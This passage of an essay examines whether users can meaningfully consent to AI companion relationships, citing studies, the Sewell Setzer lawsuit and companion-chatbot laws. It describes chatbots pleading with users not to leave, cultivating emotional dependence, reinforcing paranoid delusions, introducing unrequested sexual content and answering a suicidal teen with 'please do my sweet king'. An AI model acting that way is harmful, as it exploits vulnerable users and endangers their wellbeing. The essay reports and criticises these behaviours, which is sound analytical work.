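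A companion could benefit Ana and still keep her chatting longer than she wants, so even a clear benefit would not show that her consent is still free. The benefit does affect what should happen if her consent is in doubt, because taking away something that helps her could hurt her more than the late nights do.

### Judging a companion from inside the relationship

To renew her agreement, Ana has to judge whether the companion is still worth having, and by now she is fond of him. One respondent in Bhat's survey described a character who said he would be lonely and sad and would wait forever if the user left, which is almost what Ana's companion tells her. "Even though he's not real, he's so kind to me," the user added. The user knew the character wasn't real but still took his plea as kindness, where an outsider might have seen pressure.

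The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that chatting can change such judgments. After talking to a relationship-seeking version, people's view of their AI shifted from tool towards friend by about 14 points out of 100, though on average they still thought it closer to a tool. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings also rose by about five points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no such effect.

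One chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about whether AI systems are conscious. The versions differed only in how the researchers had adjusted them, but those adjustments shifted people's beliefs about AI in general. Ana could therefore satisfy premise 2 in her first week, when she understood what influence she would be under, and gradually lose some of that understanding by talking to the app.

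Partiality is not always a defect, since people in love often notice good qualities that others miss. Ana may know better than any outsider what the romance gives her, but she also has to judge the company's product, and her affection for a character doesn't help much with that. She may even take her doubts to the character. Another woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to go to a concert against her parents' wishes, and her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her. That may have been true, and it did her no obvious harm. It would be more worrying if the question had been whether to stop using the app, because the advice would then have come from a product whose maker earned money if she stayed.

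### Preferences that come from the chats

Suppose Ana considers all this with a clear head and still wants to continue. She would rather spend her evenings with the lover than do anything else. The chats may have produced that preference.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked at how the same 981 people in the ChatGPT trial changed their preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose AI, a human or both. Among those who had discussed personal topics with ChatGPT, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much among those who had discussed impersonal topics. Most people still chose a human, but discussing personal topics with ChatGPT for a few minutes a day had shifted some preferences.

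Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The larger shift in preference was towards talking to a person. The share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% among those who talked to a stranger, but rose only from about 68% to 70.1% among those who talked to the AI.

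Those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. This suggests another way a companion could shape Ana's preferences. It may take up evenings when she would otherwise have discovered that people are easier to talk to than she feared. She would then prefer the lover partly because she had never tried the alternative.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone forms it by adjusting to pressure or to a narrowed set of options. For example, the fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when people can consent on the basis of preferences they formed under unjust social pressure.

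Pettigrew's first example is a person who offers a guest an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. Her preference is sincere, but she has it only because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong for the guest to take the ornament. Nearly all preferences have outside causes, so her family's influence alone can't be the problem. He argues that the wrongness depends on how the pressure produced the preference. She came to want what her family demanded because really wanting it was safer than pretending, and this left her little room to decide for herself.

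Pettigrew contrasts this with the case of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society and a partner punish childlessness. Raising the child leads Holt to value being a parent and to see games that once looked dull and repetitive as a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, even though the pressure to have the first was unjust. Holt formed the new preference by paying attention to what being a parent is like, and the pressure left Holt free to make up their own mind about it.

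Ana's love for her companion could resemble Holt's love for the child. She first wanted an entertaining jealous boyfriend, and after months of attention she appreciates his jokes and the story they have written together. Even if a clinging farewell once unfairly kept her online, she may since have come to value the romance for what it is. On Pettigrew's view, she could then consent to more of it.

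Ana could also have come to want evenings with her companion in the way the first woman came to want nothing for herself. If he sulks whenever she goes out, she can avoid the unpleasantness by staying in, and stop feeling torn by no longer wanting to go out. She would sincerely say that she prefers an evening with him whether she had come to see more in him or had learned to avoid his displeasure.

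But attention may not be enough on its own. A hostage who comes to love her captor may have paid very close attention to him. Pettigrew can answer that the captor leaves her hardly any freedom or access to other points of view, and that his argument ultimately depends on people having both. But then an app must also leave Ana enough freedom and information for her attention to count.

Getting to know a companion also differs from getting to know a child, who has a character of their own and can disappoint a parent. Parents learn what they value partly through such disappointment. A companion adapts to its user, and Ana sees only what the app produces for her, so she may know the character very well and still be badly informed about the product.

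Her preference for the lover is also different from a preference for him over other people. She could form the first by attending to him, but forming the second that way would require attending to other people too. If she has hardly seen her friend Marta since the spring, her agreement to continue the romance may be sound, but her statement that she doesn't need friends deserves less weight.

### The comparison with human love

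A defender of companion apps can reply that human love also makes leaving painful, makes people partial to their partners, and changes what they want. Most people would be unhappy in a marriage that had none of these effects. A wife who stays because she could not bear to lose her husband still consents to the marriage, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't.

One reply is that human partners depend on each other, so neither can easily dictate terms, whereas the company loses very little if Ana leaves. But people also love celebrities who have never heard of them, or friends who care much less about them, and this doesn't make their choices unfree. A one-sided relationship makes it easier to exploit someone, but that person has a complaint only if exploitation actually happens.

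Kirk and colleagues reply instead that in a good human relationship, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens, and both people keep benefiting. In their trial, people became sadder about parting while feeling less understood by the AI. The contrast is useful, but the participants had not chosen their chatbots and talked to them for only a month. The researchers also did not follow any new human friendships for comparison, and some of those would surely have become less rewarding by the fourth week too.

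Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare turning to an AI with confiding in a colleague. After one warm response, people are more likely to go back to the same colleague, who may gradually replace other confidants. They argue that the effect is stronger with AI because it is always available and never tired. Their experiments with strangers don't support this, since a conversation with a person changed preferences more than one with an AI. The claim still seems plausible, because when a colleague is unavailable, people have a chance to turn to other friends.

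The most convincing reply is that dependence on a person sometimes does undermine consent. Suppose a carer keeps an old man away from his family until he relies on her for everything, and then asks him to sign his house over to her. He is competent, knows what he is signing, and may sincerely want her to have it. Many people would still say she should not keep the house, because she cultivated his dependence and then used it to get his agreement. They would not object if he had simply grown fond of a kind carer and left her something in his will.

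The comparison with human love therefore shows that dependence alone doesn't cancel consent. If Ana became attached to a companion that nobody designed to make her dependent, she can still agree to continue, much as a wife can agree to stay in her marriage. But a company that designs its characters to make users dependent can't use this comparison to count their return as consent. An intermediate case is a company that never aimed at dependence but can see from its records that Ana has deleted the app and returned four times. The company then has much less reason to take her return as agreement.

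### Renewing consent and setting limits in advance

If consent can weaken over time, an obvious remedy is to ask for it again. Bhat recommends continual consent, an idea from earlier work on technology design. In Bhat's version, the characters would check how the user is feeling, ask about the emotional pace and confirm from time to time that the user is still in control.

Such questions could help in the middle of an intense scene. They work less well for renewing Ana's consent to the whole arrangement, because she would find it hard to tell a lover she is fond of that she wants to see him less. She would also start dismissing the questions without thinking if they came often. The company could instead ask her outside the story, every few months and after any large change to the character, and show her how often she had stayed in the chat past midnight.

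*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends telling new users that, over time, the chats may reduce their preference for human support. This would at least let Ana agree in advance to the possibility of changing. People make similar decisions when they become parents or move abroad, without knowing exactly what they will want afterwards. The paper also proposes limiting how much an AI remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, on the grounds that memory speeds up attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, access to earlier chats had hardly any effect on attachment, so Ana would lose the continuity of her story for a doubtful benefit.

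Ana might learn more from a break than from a question. If the app saved her story for two weeks, she could find out how much she missed it and what else she did with the time. Coming back afterwards would be better evidence of consent than never having stopped, though not proof. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview and diary study with 16 young adults, found that people often resumed these relationships after they had ended. Some may have made a considered choice, while others may have been more like the user who kept reinstalling the app. It would help to ask Ana before the break what would count as a good reason to return, and to show her the answer at the end.

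Ana could also set limits in advance. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Ana might ask the app to close at midnight on weekdays. If she asks at 11:55 for ten more minutes, the company has to decide which request to follow.

An earlier decision shouldn't always override a later one. In her first week, Ana didn't know what the romance would come to mean to her, so it would be strange to hold her to that week's views for ever, just as it would be to hold Holt to a youthful promise never to have children. But the midnight limit can enforce a choice she made that afternoon, rather than months ago, over what she wants in bed that night. The app could let her change the limit at any time, with stricter limits taking effect at once and looser ones the next day. That would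 respect a real change of mind while protecting her from an impulse.

Once a user, Ana, has set a limit on her chats with an AI lover, the character must not beg her to lift it, because she has said in advance that she doesn't want this influence. If she sets a limit every Sunday and loosens it every Monday, the company has learned that she is trying to cut down and failing. It could offer to shorten the chats gradually and let her write an ending with the character. It shouldn't delete the character, because that could cause her the kind of grief that Replika's users felt in 2023.

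## Children and vulnerable adults

Ana is a competent adult, and premise 4 of the argument from consent assumes that every user is too. That is plainly wrong about young children. The implications for adults who are lonely, bereaved or mentally ill are less clear. Most of them can make their own decisions, but they may be easier for a company to take advantage of.

### Competence and vulnerability

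Competence to consent is a threshold. Patients differ in how well they understand an operation, but the surgeon needs a yes or no answer on whether a given patient may decide. Doctors generally look for four abilities: understanding the information, seeing that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and stating a choice. A man may understand the risks of untreated diabetes but fail to see that they apply to him because he believes his blood tests are forged.

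The competence needed to consent depends on the decision. A ten-year-old can choose a library book but can't consent to heart surgery, and an adult with a high fever may be fit to refuse a meal but not to sign a mortgage. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone is competent to use chatbots in general. A teenager may be able to decide to play a detective for an hour but unable to judge how six months of romance with an adoring character will affect her.

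Many ethicists also set a higher threshold for a valid choice when more is at stake. Leaving a chat risks very little, so a child who is too young to consent to an AI companion can still validly choose to end the conversation.

Vulnerability is how easily someone can be harmed or taken advantage of in a particular situation. It is a matter of degree and changes from week to week. A widow who sells her house two weeks after the funeral is competent to sell it, but a buyer who deliberately times a low offer for that period treats her badly. Unlike incompetence, vulnerability usually doesn't invalidate an agreement, but it gives the other party more reason to take care.

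### Minors

Minors may not be competent to give informed consent. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, cites a July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Experts told Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, that teenagers may struggle to understand the limits of chatbots, but this is an opinion rather than a test result. The experiments on farewells, intent disclosure and month-long use all recruited adults, so they can't show how a 14-year-old would respond to "I'll be so lonely." A 14-year-old is unlikely to find it easier to leave than the adults who stayed to argue with Jessie.

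Teenagers understand fiction. A 14-year-old who reads vampire romances knows that vampires aren't real. But a companion user also has to predict how she will feel after months of daily attention, and remember that a company decides how the character behaves. Adults find this difficult, and teenagers have had fewer relationships to compare with the one they have with the companion.

Sexual roleplay raises the clearest objection. Most people would not accept a 14-year-old's agreement to a sexual relationship with an adult, partly because the child is inexperienced and partly because the adult has more power. A company that stores the conversations and controls the character also has more power than the child. Some of the possible harms disappear when there is no human partner, but both reasons still apply.

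In medicine, a parent usually consents on a child's behalf. If a companion company relied on parental consent, parents would need to know what their child didn't, including what the company had tuned the characters to do. Parents can also consent only to what serves the child, and a character's plea to stay up late seems unlikely to do that.

### The case of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the lawsuit could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the account that follows is Garcia's and was never tested at trial.

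Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked to several characters, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* such as Daenerys Targaryen. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women's romantic interest. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her, and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

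He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. She asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he came right now, she answered, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

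Garcia alleges in her complaint that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. The messages give some reason to doubt this. He wrote under invented names, as people do in roleplay, but he also believed that she suffered when he was away. He may have been somewhere between pretending and believing, as some adults are.

Sewell's last exchange with the chatbot would be just as troubling if he had fully understood the fiction. In a story about parted lovers, "come home" means a reunion, and the character answered as a lover would. Sewell was apparently talking about his own death. Even competent consent to a romance could not have permitted that answer, because by then he was no longer role-playing. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never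 told him that it wasn't human and that he needed to talk to someone who could help.

In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also held that the company had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

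Two of the judge's other rulings bear more directly on consent. Garcia disowned any contract her son had made as a minor, and the judge let her pursue a claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from his fees and data. His acceptance of the terms of service therefore gave them little protection at that stage. On the claim that the company had failed to warn of the dangers, the judge noted that plaintiffs who already know a product's risks cannot win, so an informed adult could lose such a claim where a child's family might win.

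In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle cases from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and according to Nolan the filings contain no admission of liability.

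The settlement left the main legal questions open. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, lists three: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it caused a particular death when many factors contribute to suicide, and whether the constitutional right to free speech protects what it generates. Calvert has argued that it does, while Conway wrote only that, at such an early stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the characters' output was speech. No one decided what Sewell had understood, or whether a 14-year-old can agree to such a relationship. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published by an app maker in October 2026, says that no court had yet found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

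Before the settlement, when Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, lawyers for the families worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect young users who had become dependent. Another lawyer complained in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that an age limit doesn't change the company's incentives, and that some adults are susceptible to the same manipulation.

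### Delusions and suicidal crises

A diagnosis does not determine whether an adult is competent. Many people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia make their own decisions well most of the time. During an episode, however, a person may lose the ability to see how the facts apply to him. He might still say that chatbots are computer programs but be sure that the one he is using has a message for him.

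*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot could contribute to this. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The researchers use it as an analogy and do not claim that chatbots believe anything.

On their account, the process begins with the agreeableness models learn from training on people's preferences. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues are whispering about him. The chatbot treats his suspicion as reasonable, in fluent, confident language. He becomes surer of it, and his next message is more suspicious. Because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, its next reply is likely to be more suspicious too. If he has stopped seeing his friends, nobody is there to offer a different explanation.

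The same process can strengthen his beliefs about the chatbot. If he treats it as someone who cares about him, it tends to reply in that role, which makes the belief more convincing. Even a user who clearly understood at first that the chat was fiction could lose that understanding this way.

Suppose Ana and her AI lover are writing a thriller in which the neighbours are spies. On Monday she invents a van outside the house, and he warns her to stay away from the window. If she were becoming paranoid, by Friday she might tell him about a real van, and he would treat it as the next clue. A human co-author would probably notice the change in her. The character might give the same reply on both days, but on Friday she would no longer be taking part in the story she agreed to.

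Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this account in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because the simulation had no human participants, it can only show that a model adapts to a paranoid partner, not whether a real person would.

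The evidence about people is weaker. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British mental health clinics. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Such cases can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first, since people who are becoming unwell may also turn to chatbots more.

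Some people may be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a partner who can't reject them. Users may be at risk even if they don't think the character is a person. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they thought a chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. Someone could therefore remember that a character is artificial and still trust what it tells him about his neighbours.

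A person in a suicidal crisis may know exactly what the character is, but despair can make it very hard to weigh the options. The crisis may pass within hours or days, but until then correct information may not be enough. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, and it disputes what caused his death. Even if all those messages were accurate and well worded, he may not have been in a state to act on them.

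People whose illness comes and goes can make some decisions in advance. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while she is well, ask an app to stop all stories if she begins writing about secret missions at four in the morning. She has a stronger claim than Ana to be held to her earlier choice, because by then she may not be competent to change it, whereas Ana's midnight limit set one of her competent choices against another.

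### Lonely and grieving adults

Loneliness does not stop people from understanding what a chatbot is, and grief seldom does for long. The bereaved user who "just wanted to pretend" knew what they were doing. Premise 4 is generally true for these adults. The doubts are whether they choose freely, since they may have few other sources of support, and how the company uses that fact.

The evidence that children and vulnerable adults come to more harm is mixed. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users that accompanied the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Dohnány and colleagues say that a subset of the most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes in this research. However, Suh and colleagues, whose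 sample was much smaller, did not find that loneliness predicted problematic use a year later.

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies exploit lonely adults. They describe Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people who had experienced childhood trauma. Some apps then charge for intimacy bit by bit. One user had to pay to hear a voice message that came with a note in which the character called sending it "a bit intimate". Muldoon and Parke also cite an analysis of app-store reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika characters introducing sexual content that users hadn't asked for and ignoring requests to stop.

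Some critics use the term "cruel companionship" for apps that promise connection but can deepen the isolation that made the promise attractive. On their account, the user confides in a system that has nothing at stake, and may stop practising the skills that friendship requires. If they are right, the companion only seems like a good option to an isolated user.

An argument from exploitation doesn't need that claim. A widower could have a complaint even if an evening with an AI companion is the best one available to him and makes him happier. A driver stuck in a snowstorm is better off paying a tow-truck owner ten times the usual price than spending the night in the car, and he agrees to pay with full knowledge. Most people would still say that the owner wronged him by using his lack of alternatives to get terms that nobody with a choice would accept. His consent can't answer this complaint,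 because he consented only for lack of alternatives.

Profiting from a need is exploitation only if the terms are unfair; otherwise every baker would exploit the hungry. The price of a companion hardly seems unfair. Muldoon and Parke quote an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use. The other terms are more doubtful. A woman with plenty of friends would probably delete an app that begged her to stay every night or charged her to hear a love message, but the widower may put up with both. Whatever the company gains from that difference comes from his loneliness. Character.AI's heavy losses do not refute this, since a tow-truck business can overcharge stranded drivers and still fail.

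A company might reply that it didn't make him lonely, and that he would be worse off without the app. This is a good argument against a ban but a poor defence of the terms, because the company could offer him the same companionship without the begging.

### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Critics of companion apps often call lonely users vulnerable and conclude that these users' consent doesn't count. A defender of these users has several objections to that conclusion.

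Lonely adults are usually competent to consent to using a companion app. A lonely accountant who can manage her clients' taxes can understand the app. If loneliness alone made people incompetent, they would also be unfit to marry or sell a house, which nobody believes.

A rule that treated lonely people as incompetent would also be insulting. It would tell an adult that she is a worse judge of how to spend her evenings than someone who doesn't know whether her sister calls or how her last three attempts at making friends went. People who spend every evening with a television or a dog rarely have to prove that they are competent to do so. Muldoon and Parke complain that companies define users mainly by what their social lives lack, and such a rule would do the same. It might also discourage people from admitting they are lonely, which men already do less readily than women.

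Banning a companion to protect its users could also take away something that helps them, and hurt those who rely on it most. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report feeling happier and having fewer suicidal thoughts after using chatbots. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide prevention information.

I find no good answer to the first two points, and the third should make anyone cautious about bans.

 

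But the objection protects only the user's choices, not the company's conduct. A law against loan sharks does not imply that borrowers are stupid. A rule that characters must let people leave does not stop the accountant from having a companion, or from spending every evening with him. Some such rules would remove something users want, such as a jealous lover's plea, but the company can let adults ask for it separately, outside the story.

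Philosophers also distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides a competent person's informed choice, from soft paternalism, which interferes only to check whether a choice is informed and voluntary, or to protect someone who can't make such a choice. Stopping a man at a broken bridge to ask whether he knows it is broken is soft paternalism. Barring children from romantic roleplay is also soft, as is pausing a story when a user seems to be losing touch with reality. Barring lonely adults from AI companions would be hard paternalism, and the objection applies fully to it.

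### Finding the users at risk

Soft paternalism towards adults requires a company to know which users need help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. JURIST reports that ChatGPT had 800 million users at the time, which works out to about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, with some overlap.

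Suppose a company screens those 800 million users for heightened attachment, and exactly 1.2 million of them have it. The table shows the results two imaginary tests would give, with error rates assumed for illustration.

| Test | Attached users found | Attached users missed | Other users wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of the others | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
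| Finds 60% of attached users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others | 720,000 | 480,000 | 798,800 | 47% |

About seven of every eight people the first test flags are not unusually attached, although the test sounds accurate. This happens because 1% of the other users far outnumber the people the company is looking for. The stricter test wrongly flags a tenth as many people but misses four times as many attached users.

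This problem also affects the 0.15% estimate. If a system like the stricter test had flagged 0.15% of users, the true share would be about 0.08%, or fewer than 700,000 people, because most of the flags would be mistakes. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

Screening would work better on a companion app if attachment is more common there. Suppose 100,000 of an app's million users are unusually attached. The first test would find 90,000 of them, miss 10,000 and wrongly flag 9,000 other users. Ten out of eleven flags would then be correct.

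However, roleplay would probably raise the error rates. A tragic hero's farewell can sound like a message from a user in crisis, and Sewell's promise to come home sounded like a line from a romance. In a later post on recognising context, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. A filter that checks each message separately for explicit statements would miss them.

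A company's response to a flag should depend on how much harm the response would do if the flag were wrong. Locking out everyone the first test flagged would wrongly take a chatbot away from almost eight million people. Offering flagged users a crisis line, or asking them outside the story whether they are all right, would only briefly irritate those flagged by mistake. The company could also let every user leave after one goodbye unless they had asked for something else. That requires no screening, and it would protect the 120,000 people the test missed.

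## How laws and developers' rules treat a user who has agreed

Suppose Ana complains to a regulator that her app pleads with her every night. The company replies that she is an adult, knew she was talking to an AI and asked for a jealous boyfriend. Whether this reply helps the company depends on the kind of rule the regulator enforces. Some rules require a company to give users certain information, and the company has complied with them if it gave Ana that information. Others forbid a design or a practice, and her agreement matters only if the rule takes consent into account.

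### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers systems using techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The system must also distort someone's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold, and lack of consent is not one of them.

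The EU AI Act's ban can also apply when the user knows about the technique. Every EU law opens with recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, extends the ban to techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this includes subliminal techniques. So the Act does not follow the philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden. But open influence rarely meets this condition. Ana can put the phone down, so "not able to resist" would probably describe her only if she had become dependent.

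Consent appears once in the recital, in a passage on medical treatment. The bans should not affect lawful treatment, such as physical rehabilitation or treatment of a mental illness, if it follows the law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent". A clinic could therefore use an AI system to treat a patient's phobia in ways that might otherwise look manipulative, though consent is only one of the standards it has to meet. A companion company can't rely on this passage just by advertising its app as good for wellbeing. But the passage doesn't prove that consent is irrelevant elsewhere, since legislators can mention one clear case without ruling on the rest.

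Outside medicine, Ana's agreement can still help the company as evidence. If she has turned on a setting that lets her AI lover plead with her once at bedtime, it is hard to argue that the plea impaired her ability to decide, or that she would have gone to bed without it. Her choice of a "jealous" character is much weaker evidence, because she may not have expected him to plead when she really was leaving.

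The condition about harm probably excludes most farewells. The recital describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or finances, and losing an hour's sleep once does not qualify. But the recital also counts harm that accumulates over time. If Ana lost an hour every night for six months and then lost her job, the case against the company would be stronger. The company could not defend itself by showing that it never meant to hurt her, because the recital does not require intent to harm. A company whose characters learned to plead from their training data could argue that nobody used the technique "purposefully", but that argument would be less convincing once the company had seen how the pleading affected users.

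Paragraph 1(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if the company deceives no one, so an honest notice is less of a defence here. Loneliness is not listed. A court might count isolation as a social situation, but the recital's examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. A lonely widower who puts up with a chatbot's nightly begging could therefore be exploited in the ordinary sense without the ban protecting him.

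Nobody can be sure exactly which practices Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the article requires a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on it are not binding.

### Rules that inform the user

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. If an AI system interacts directly with people, the company must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the first interaction. This duty does not apply if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Ana chose her lover in an app that advertises AI companions, so the company could argue that it doesn't have to tell her.

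California's SB 243 has a similar exception. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, shows that a company must give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The test depends on what a reasonable person in Ana's position would believe, even if Ana herself believes otherwise. A company could still have to give a notice if its companion claims to be "fully flesh and blood", as one told Phillips.

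New York's 2025 companion law also covers users who already know they are talking to an AI. WSHU (2025) reports that it requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not interacting with a human. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

Besides disclosure about AI, both states' laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. SB 243 has no exception for an adult who would rather not see crisis referrals, or for a user who is writing a tragedy. A company therefore has to judge whether a despairing line comes from a character or from the person typing. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

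SB 243 makes some allowance for fiction by exempting video game chatbots that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A suspect in a detective game would qualify if he could discuss only the case. Ana's lover would not, because she can leave the story and tell him about her day at work.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and some procedure for suicidal users. Most also give minors extra protection.

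A few provisions go beyond notices and apply to adults. Washington's law requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Read literally, this could forbid the suspect in Ana's android scene from saying that he is human, even though she wrote the scene and knows the answer. Several states bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other professions, including dietitians and lawyers. These rules might apply when a user asks a character to play her therapist.

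### Rules that forbid a design

In autumn 2026, California and New York passed laws that forbid certain companion designs for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. From July 2027, companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The companion must not ask for money in return for continuing the relationship. A character that told a departing child "Don't go, I'll be so lonely" would break at least two of these rules.

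By default, the law also bars companions from carrying memories from one conversation into another or sending notifications, and it limits a child to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day. A parent can change these settings, with some further conditions on memory for those aged 16 and over. But California does not let parents give permission for a companion to manipulate a child through romance or claims to have feelings.

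SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion may leave six months in which neither the old reminders nor their replacements are required.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve unsafe features.

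Two of the features the law lists address defences that a companion company might offer. One is output suggesting that the companion is a "real or fictional" character who is human, alive or experiences human emotions, so calling the chat a story doesn't help the company. The other is emotional appeals, whether "prompted or unprompted", so the company can't rely on the user having asked for them. Only the feature about emotional questions makes an exception for requests, because it covers questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. The law also voids any contract term that waives a company's liability, so a box ticked at sign-up can't protect the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

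Both laws are about children, but they also affect adults whose age the company hasn't checked. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's law requires a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York's law forbids the twelve features for any user until the company has established that the user is an adult. Ana's own word is not enough, because a company may accept a user's statement about her age only if she says she is a minor.

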